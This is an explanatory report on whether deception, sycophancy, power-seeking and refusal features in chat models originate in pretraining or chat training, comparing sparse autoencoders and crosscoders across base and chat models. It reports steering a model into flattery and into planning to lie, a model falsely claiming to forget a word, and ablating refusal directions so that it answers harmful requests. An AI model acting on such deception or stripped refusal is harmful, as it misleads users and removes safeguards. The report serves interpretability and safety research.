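# Whether safety-relevant sparse autoencoder features come from pretraining or from chat training

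## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a large language model's internal activity, or activations, into parts that a person can interpret. It learns many directions in those activations, and each direction tends to become active on one kind of text, such as mentions of a particular bridge, bugs in computer code, or scenes in which someone lies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported directions for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them) in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot model then in public use.

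A chatbot's training has two broad phases. Its developer first trains it to predict text, most of which people wrote (pretraining), and then trains it to answer as an assistant (chat training). A deception feature in the finished model could date from either phase. If it was there by the end of pretraining, the model may have learned it from novels, news reports and forum arguments about people who deceive each other. If it first appeared during chat training, something about turning the model into an assistant produced it. Concluding that a feature from pretraining is harmless, or that one from chat training is a warning sign, would take a separate argument, after establishing when the feature appeared.

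### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a document, and its weights are adjusted to give more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a network that has only been pretrained a "base model". In one of the paper's examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what he is hiding. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas", and they view the assistant as one such persona, which later training refines.

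Post-training, or chat training, is everything that comes after, and its product is the chat model. It usually combines three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example dialogues, with the same next-token objective as before.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse.
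- In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the training settings for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The SFT loss counts only the assistant's tokens, and the RL reward is ten times the score of an automatic verifier. Neither objective includes a term for the model's internal features, so any change chat training makes to a deception feature is a side effect of making some answers more likely than others.

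Mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data, complicates the distinction between pretraining and chat training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, then on a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. They call the result Olmo 3 Base, but the mid-training data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) likewise counts about 100 billion tokens of mid-training as part of base-model training. A recent base model may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and a feature in it need not come from ordinary human writing. The cleanest comparison would use a checkpoint from before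 mid-training, which most developers don't release.

### From activations to labelled latents

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two hypotheses motivate using SAEs on this vector. The linear representation hypothesis is that the model represents concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents many more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are roughly right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and an SAE is an attempt to recover that set.

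Take an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ entries and a dictionary with $F$ latents, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder's learned direction for latent $i$, and $c_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either silent or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from a learned constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ and a weighted sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, one for each latent:

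$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Training minimizes the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

over many activation vectors. The left-hand term penalizes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes activity and so pushes the SAE to explain each vector with few latents. The norm of the decoder direction appears in it because the SAE could otherwise escape the penalty by making its activations tiny and its decoder directions long.

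A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its activation $f_i$ and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The word "feature" is better kept for the property of the language model that researchers take the latent to represent, though Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, use it for both. Latents and features don't always match one to one, because an SAE may split one feature across several latents or miss it altogether.

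The training loss does not refer to meaning, so researchers label the latents after training. They run a large corpus through the model, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and have a person or another language model describe what the passages have in common. Later studies often start from these descriptions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects its sycophancy features by their descriptions. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) gives a language model a definition of sycophancy, the description of a latent and its top activating tokens, and asks for a yes or no. A latent labelled "sycophancy" is therefore one whose strongest activations, in the corpus searched, fall on text about or containing sycophancy, which does not establish how the model itself behaves.

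A latent's label can be tested for specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active, and for sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues checked specificity by having Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations for each of several latents. Strong activations scored well, and weak ones scored lower. They found sensitivity much harder to measure. A deception latent could be very specific and still be inactive during most deception.

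### The labelled features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues remains the usual starting point because they were early to apply the method to a large production model and looked for safety-relevant features. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

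Their sycophancy features include one for effusive praise, which is most active on text such as courtiers flattering the Emperor Nero, one for sarcastic praise, which is common in forum comments, and one for "me too" expressions of sympathy. Under deception, they list features for people who trick others, for people who lie about what they have done, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The passages that activate the last of these are mostly about revenge, such as one about a character who keeps silent for nearly ten years. A feature for "treacherous turns" is active on text about companies that turn on their users once they dominate a market, and about a prosecutor who might go back on a deal. The power-seeking group covers the desire to seize power, world domination, and villains' plots to take over the world. Almost all of the example text is about people, and much of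 it apparently comes from film dialogue and online discussion.

To test whether the latents also affect what the model writes, the team used steering. At every token, they split the activation vector into the part the SAE reconstructs and the remaining error, set one latent to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. Without steering, the model told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that it was an old idiom. With the sycophantic praise latent at five times its maximum observed activation, the model called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius. With a secrecy latent at five times its maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. Steering could also make answers more truthful. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it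 claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot do this. A latent for internal conflict was active just before that answer, and setting it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget.

To produce these effects, Templeton and colleagues typically had to set latents to values outside the range they had observed in the SAE's training data. They suspect that this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents would normally be active together. Even if they are right, nobody had observed the model reaching five times the maximum activation without intervention. The experiment shows that the direction can produce flattery, but not how often it does so in the ordinary model.

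The paper doesn't test where these features come from, but it says that pretraining on varied text should be enough to produce all of them, since the model has read countless stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. It also warns against reading much into the features' existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The expectation about pretraining is reasonable, but the paper studies the fine-tuned model, and a feature found there could have come from either pretraining or fine-tuning.

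### A dictionary built without dialogues

Anthropic trained the SAEs on text that resembled parts of the pretraining data and contained none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogues on which Claude was fine-tuned. The example passages used for labelling came from two public collections of mostly web text and also lacked these dialogues. Templeton and colleagues list the missing dialogues among superficial limitations. That seems fair for their purpose, which was to show that the method works on a large model, but the omission is a serious limitation when trying to determine where the features came from.

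An SAE has a limited number of latents, and its loss favours using them for whatever is common in its training text. A feature that is active only when the model is about to answer a user would barely help reconstruct web pages, so it would probably get no latent. The 2024 dictionaries therefore sample the features of a chat model that ordinary text activates, which are the ones most likely to come from pretraining. So the human, literary flavour of the list is weak evidence that chat training adds little.

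An experiment on a much smaller model shows how large the effect can be. The Alignment Forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The post tests how well each SAE could reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activation at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to beat a single latent from the chat-data SAE. The web-text SAE's best-aligned latent was active around words like "bomb" and was apparently a general marker of harm, whereas the chat-data SAE's was active at the end of a harmful request, where a refusal would begin.

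This result comes from one small model with one SAE per dataset, so the size of the gap may not carry over to Claude, though the effect is in the direction one would expect. In a further result that bears directly on origin, an SAE trained on the *base* model's activations over conversations rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations over web text. A dictionary can therefore lack a latent because of the text the researchers used to train the SAE, even when the model has the feature.

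Anthropic's SAE had never seen "Human:" and "Assistant:" prompts, but one of its latents was active across a wide range of them. In ordinary text, it was active on interviews, secretaries and video game characters. When the team set this latent to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model answered that it was a person who was there to help. The assistant character evidently draws partly on features that web text also activates. These results don't show how much of the character comes from such features, and Marks and colleagues note a possible bias, since researchers will mostly find features carried over from pretraining if those are easier to interpret than features learned in post-training.

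### Four possible origins

The question "Does the feature exist in the base model?" is too coarse to test. Any vector is a direction in the base model's activation space, so existence has to mean that the model's activations along the feature's direction vary with the relevant content, and that its later layers respond to that direction. We can compare the base and chat models because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the same layer uses at least roughly the same coordinates in both. There are four cases to distinguish, using the sycophantic praise feature as an example.

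1. The direction exists in the base model, and both models use it alike. It is active on the same passages in both, and adding it to the activations of either produces flattering text.
2. The direction exists in the base model but becomes active in new contexts after chat training. Courtiers' speeches activate it in both models. A user's request for feedback on an essay activates it only in the chat model.
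3. The direction exists in the base model, but chat training rotates or strengthens it. The chat model's version points somewhat elsewhere, reaches higher activations, or has more effect on the output.
4. The direction is new. No direction in the base model's activations does the same work, and adding the chat model's direction to the base model does nothing recognizable.

The boundaries between these cases are matters of degree. A standard measure of how far a direction has turned is the cosine of the angle between its old and new versions. A cosine of 0.9, or about 26 degrees, still means the two are close, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero. The cutoff below which a rotated direction counts as new is a convention. The cases can also combine, since a direction can turn slightly and also become active in new contexts.

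An SAE trained on one model and applied to the other can show that a direction carries over, but a good average reconstruction could hide a change in when a latent is active. A crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once, is meant to pick out new directions. It is harder to show that a feature is new than that it carried over, because failing to find it in the base model may only mean that the dictionary was poor or the wrong text was used.

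### Concept features and dispositions

Suppose the sycophantic praise latent is active while a chat model reads a novel in which a courtier flatters a king. Here the latent acts as a concept feature: it represents a topic or trait wherever it occurs, whoever has it. Now suppose a user submits a poor essay, the assistant calls it superb, and the same latent is active during the reply. The assistant may have a disposition to flatter, a standing tendency to act that way in its own replies, and the latent may help drive it. Or the latent may be representing flattery in the text, as it did with the novel, except that the model has just written this text itself.

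Neither the activation alone nor strong steering settles which it is. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This doesn't show that Claude had a prior tendency to think it was a bridge, because any concept feature takes over the output when pushed hard enough. The model praised "Stop and smell the roses" under steering but corrected the user without it, and the praise could be the same kind of effect.

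Better evidence that the latent plays a role in a disposition would come from the unsteered model, if the latent were active before the first word of praise and removing it made the assistant's verdicts on bad essays more honest. Even then, it could still be a concept feature, because the model might use one direction both to recognize flattery in a novel and to produce it in a reply. In that case, chat training would have put an existing concept to a new use. Chat training could also create a direction that only detects something about the chat format and drives no behaviour of interest. A feature's origin is therefore distinct from its effect on the assistant's replies, and how well the origin predicts the effect is an open question.

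## Applying one model's sparse autoencoder to the other

Researchers can compare a base model with its chat version by training an SAE on one and applying it to the other. If the base model's SAE can reconstruct the chat model's activations at a given layer, most of what the chat model represents there lies along directions the base model already used. Researchers have run this test on about ten pairs of models since 2024, and the SAE usually reconstructs the other model's activations well. This is decent evidence about most features, but much weaker evidence about any particular one, such as a feature for deception.

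### How the test works

Take an SAE trained on the base model's activations at one layer, usually a middle layer of the residual stream. The experimenter runs the chat model on some text, replaces each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and lets the later layers compute their predictions from the reconstruction. Anything the base dictionary can't express disappears at this point. The damage shows up in the model's loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To put the damage on a scale, the experimenter also measures the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

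$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model. A value of 100% means the replacement did not increase the loss, and 0% means it increased the loss as much as substituting zeros did.

The other common measure looks only at the vectors themselves:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

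Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation, so the value is negative if the reconstructions are worse than using the average every time. Every reconstruction error lowers variance explained, whereas loss recovered depends only on errors that change the model's predictions. Experimenters usually also count the active latents per token, because an SAE might need far more latents than usual to reconstruct unfamiliar activations. They compare the results with those of an SAE trained on the chat model itself.

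### Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

The group that published *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* had run the first test of this kind a few months earlier, in July 2024. It trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version of each of three models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. All the SAEs learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The results for Mistral, with about 131,000 latents at layer 16, were as follows on Pile text:

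| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat model | chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| base model | chat model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| base model | base model | 95 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| chat model | base model | 72 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

On the chat model, the two SAEs are nearly tied on loss recovered. But almost any sensible reconstruction scores above 90% on this measure, because the baseline is the loss after zeroing the residual stream. That loss is 10.37, the same as guessing evenly among Mistral's 32,000 tokens. Comparing what each SAE misses is more informative. The base SAE fails to recover 1.15% of the loss, against 0.99% for the chat SAE, and leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, against 30.8%. The base SAE is therefore somewhat worse on both measures, by about a sixth on the first and a quarter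 on the second, and it uses more latents.

The chat SAE does worse on the base model than the base SAE does on the chat model. It raises the base model's loss by 0.28, whereas the base model's own SAE raises it by 0.12. This is the more surprising direction, because if chat training mainly added features to an otherwise unchanged model, the chat SAE would contain the old features and some new ones, and should work well on the base model. The pattern doesn't look as if chat training simply added features, but I wouldn't rely much on this result with a single SAE per model, and the chat SAE's low count of active latents may partly explain it.

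When applied to the Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat model, the base SAE explained far less of the variance than the chat SAE (59.2% against 76.1%) but recovered more of the loss (97.64% against 95.75%). Evidently, much of what the base SAE missed had little effect on predicting the next token of web text.

Because people usually give chat models instructions, the group also had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on the answers. The base SAE recovered 97.42% of the loss and the chat SAE 97.67%. Both degraded the model considerably more here than on the Pile. The chat model's loss on its own answers was only 0.16 without an SAE, and either SAE roughly tripled it.

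All the figures so far exclude outliers, which are activation vectors with an unusually large norm. They make up less than 1% of the total and mostly occur at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. The SAEs reconstruct the other model's outliers very poorly. Including them lowers the base SAE's variance explained from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral's chat model and to −160% on Qwen's. Excluding them seems reasonable when studying features for deception or flattery, but it means the figures measure transfer only on ordinary tokens.

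On Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed even without the outliers. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, a recovery of only 25%. In the other direction, the chat SAE had nearly 7,000 latents active per token on the base model, compared with 60 on the chat model. The proposed explanation is that the weights of this base model and its chat version differ far more than those of other pairs. That difference may help explain the failure, but it doesn't show that Gemma's chat training created many new features. An SAE's encoder has fixed directions and offsets, so if fine-tuning shifts or stretches the activations as a whole, every latent can activate incorrectly even if all the old features are still present.

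Fine-tuning the SAE gives some support to a similar explanation for the other two models. The group trained Mistral's base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, whereas training from scratch had taken 800 million. With outliers included, variance explained rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the chat SAE's 69.4%. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens raised it from −160% to 74.2%. The SAEs seem unlikely to have learned thousands of new concepts from so little data, so most of the mismatch was probably in offsets and magnitudes. The group didn't check whether the latents still meant the same things after fine-tuning, and didn't try the method on Gemma.

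### Later models and other kinds of fine-tuning

The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* repeated the test on models fine-tuned for narrower purposes. A Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics gave results similar to the chat model's. The base SAE raised its loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the base model, while variance explained fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Gemma's base SAE again failed to transfer, this time to a Gemma v1 2B chat model further fine-tuned on Python code. It raised that model's loss by 4.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Comparing the activations directly could have predicted both results, since the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same token was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma.

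The failure on Gemma was specific to that version of the model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and tested the base SAEs on 1,024 answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. The match was again less close on variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "re-weights" the base model's features and also adds some chat-specific ones with little influence on the next token. The added features would lower variance explained but barely affect the loss. Qwen's results also fit this suggestion, although a general shift in the activations that had no effect on later layers would produce the same numbers.

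*Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tests them on the chat version using about 4,000 real user conversations. Replacing the chat model's layer 15 activations with a base SAE's reconstruction raised its loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. The paper rightly doesn't conclude that the SAE fits the chat model better, since predictions on the chat data may simply be more robust to errors. The base SAEs did noticeably worse on the chat model only at the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into token probabilities. *Llama Scope* doesn't explore why, but the two models may simply differ most where they predict the next word.

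These tests change the model and the text at the same time, so they can't show which change causes the loss in quality. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Feature Drift*. They trained base SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Switching from pretraining text to chat conversations while keeping the base model increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3%. So most of the loss in quality when base SAEs are applied to chat models comes from the conversations rather than from changes to the weights during chat training.

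For Qwen 2.5, neither switch made much difference. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If that's right, this is the mid-training problem again, and the success of Qwen's base SAEs is weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary human writing.

Google has since released Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Others can therefore run the same comparison on newer and larger models.

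### What a good average can hide

Suppose the base SAE had no latent for a safety-relevant feature of the chat model, and that feature was active on one token in 100,000. The July 2024 evaluations used between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of Pile text, so the feature would have been active about once, if at all. A complete failure on that token would have changed the loss recovered by far less than the last digit in the table. The SAE could be missing dozens of such features and still score 98.85%.

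The refusal experiment described earlier is an example of this. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that, on chat conversations, its web-text SAE explained 75.4% of the variance and its chat-data SAE 81.2%. The gap of about six points on this ordinary measure doesn't show how much better the chat-data SAE captured refusal. Removing the chat-data SAE's refusal latent from the model also stopped refusals more effectively than removing the web-text SAE's closest latent, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

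In the comparisons above, the chat SAEs for Mistral and Qwen were trained on web text, as the base SAEs were. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues put chat markers around pretraining documents, but the documents were not dialogues. Like the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, these chat SAEs probably lack latents for features tied to the assistant's replies, so a base SAE could match them without capturing those features. The chat SAEs in *Feature Drift* are better in this respect because they were trained on real conversations. They also left about 9% less variance unexplained than the base SAEs did, despite having a quarter as much training data.

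A latent missing from the base SAE may not cause a large reconstruction error. Mistral's SAE dictionary has about 131,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If chat training created a wholly new direction, some combination of old ones would probably point partly the same way. The SAE would then reconstruct the new direction as a mixture of familiar latents with a modest error, which would look like a new use of old features. Because a base SAE can describe the chat model only with the latents it already has, transfer tests are biased toward the view that chat training adds nothing.

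### Two dictionaries for the same model

Training a separate SAE on each model and looking for latents in the chat SAE with no match in the base SAE doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because even two SAEs trained on the same model don't find the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%, and even across nine seeds, about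 35% of the latents appeared in only one SAE. Many of the unmatched latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so they weren't just failures of training.

If two such SAEs were both trained on Llama's base model, about 70% of the latents in one would have no partner in the other. If someone instead trained one on the base model and one on the chat version, and found that 75% of the chat SAE's latents had no partner, the result would be only about 5 percentage points above that baseline. Any count of "new" latents needs this control, which means training at least two SAEs per model. The opposite error is possible with Gemma Scope. Its team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, which could make the dictionaries look more alike than independently trained ones would.

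The 30% overlap is probably close to a worst case. Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, and it depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The Llama SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activity, the type used for Claude 3 Sonnet, overlapped with each other much more. But the largest Claude dictionary had 34 million latents, and the stability of small ReLU dictionaries may not hold at that size.

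Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in almost none. The unstable latents were rarer and more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Across runs, they covered roughly the same subspace but divided it along different axes. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

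These findings lead to opposite predictions about whether a latent labelled sycophancy or deception is stable. Abstract latents tend to be stable and rare ones unstable, and such a latent represents a concept that is fairly abstract but also rare in most training text. I don't think one can guess which effect is stronger, but it would be easy enough to measure.

Two SAEs can reconstruct almost equally well while having few latents in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the one trained on 500 million on loss, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched a latent in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly indistinguishable in quality from the larger run's, but still only 29%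 of latents strictly matched. A transfer test avoids this problem because the dictionary stays fixed, but the score still doesn't show whether each latent does the same job in both models.

### Following individual latents

Finding that out requires keeping the base SAE and examining its latents one at a time, which the course project did for 1,000 randomly chosen latents. It computed the correlation between each latent's activations in the base model and in the fine-tuned model over a large sample of tokens. For the mathematics version of Mistral, the mean correlation was 0.958, so on ordinary text nearly all of these latents respond to the same tokens as before. For Gemma the mean was 0.39, but about a tenth of the latents were still above 0.8. Some latents may therefore still respond to the same tokens even when the SAE as a whole has stopped working.

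A high correlation on ordinary text is consistent with both models using a direction in the same way, but the latent may also have become active in new contexts. Galichin and colleagues looked for such changes, which they call feature drift. They compared the two models on identical tokens and kept only the 13 to 17% where the activations had clearly diverged (cosine similarity below 0.9). Of all the latents active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50% were active in both. Even so, the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation was closer to that activation than the base model's own activation was. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. Their result is compatible with that, but a small change in input may change many of a TopK SAE's active latents, and a base SAE would represent even a new direction as a mixture of old ones.

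Their case study on refusal is stronger, because it includes interventions. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the base-SAE latents that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, separately for each model. Of the top 64 latents in the chat model, only 5 were also among the top 64 in the base model. They then combined each set of 64 into the best available approximation of the chat model's refusal direction:

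- The latents chosen from the chat model's activity gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the real one. Removing it from the chat model cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of all harmless requests.
- The latents chosen from the base model's activity gave a cosine of 0.34. Removing that direction only lowered the share of safe answers to about 70%, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

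So a base dictionary contains latents that can control refusal in the chat model, but on harmful requests the base model mostly activates other ones. This looks like the case in which an old direction becomes active in new contexts after chat training. But a cosine of 0.51 means that the approximation captures only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, so the rest could include a new component. The two models also saw the requests in different formats, one with the proper chat markers and the other with only a line break after the instruction, which could account for some of the difference in active latents.

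Some base models refuse harmful requests, so Galichin and colleagues go too far when they also describe refusal as absent from base models. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the post traces refusal in the base and chat versions to the same kind of direction, and a steering vector from the chat model could switch refusal on or off in the base model. This suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism, at least in these models.

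None of these experiments tests a latent labelled deception, power-seeking or sycophancy in both the base and the chat model. Researchers could easily apply the same methods by taking such a latent from a base model's SAE, recording its activation in both models on the same novels and user conversations, and then steering both models with it. The refusal results are an imperfect guide to what they would find, because developers deliberately train chat models to refuse, whereas any sycophancy or deception that chat training produces is usually a side effect.

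## Training one dictionary on both models, and why it overcounts new features

A base model's SAE has no latents for anything that chat training added, and two SAEs trained separately on the same model can have mostly different latents. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one dictionary from both models. Each latent has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model, so nobody has to match latents afterwards. If a latent's base direction shrinks to zero, the latent is a candidate for a feature that chat training created. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported several thousand such candidates in Claude 3 Sonnet. Later tests on smaller models showed that most such candidates are at least partly present in the base model too.

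### One encoder and two decoders

The experimenter runs the same text through both models and, at each token, takes the residual-stream vectors at one layer, $\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder reads both vectors and computes a single activation for each latent:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} + c_i)$$

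Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from the same activations, each with its own directions and its own constant vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

$$\|\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

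This differs from an ordinary SAE trained on the two vectors joined end to end only in its penalty on activity, often called the L1 penalty. An ordinary SAE would multiply each activation by the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, whereas the crosscoder multiplies it by the sum of the two lengths. Shortening the base direction always lowers that sum by the amount removed, so the crosscoder's penalty tends to push weak base directions all the way to zero. The joined length falls by less and less as the base direction approaches zero, so penalizing it puts little pressure on what remains. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that a penalty on the joined length doesn't produce model-specific latents.

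To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder directions:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

This relative decoder norm is 0 if the latent has only a base direction, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if it has only a chat direction. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent base-only at 0.1 or below, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only at 0.9 or above. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

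### The first results, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, less than half a percent of the dictionary in each case.

For nearly all the shared latents, the two decoder directions were closely aligned. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents represent the same concept and have the same function in both models, which fits the good average results of the transfer tests. For a few thousand shared latents, however, the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. They didn't investigate these in depth, but suspect that the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. If so, about as many existing features changed direction as new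 ones appeared. These latents may not be very important for safety, though. In similar models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with poorly aligned directions tend to be tied to specific contexts, often to a single token, so they are unlikely to represent something as abstract as deception.

Some of the base-only latents are relevant to safety. They represent exchanges between a human and an assistant that conflict with the behaviour Anthropic trains into Claude. One apparent example is a latent for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The base model evidently had some representation of how other assistants talk, presumably from its training text. These latents suggest that chat training modified an existing concept of an assistant by removing or rewriting part of it.

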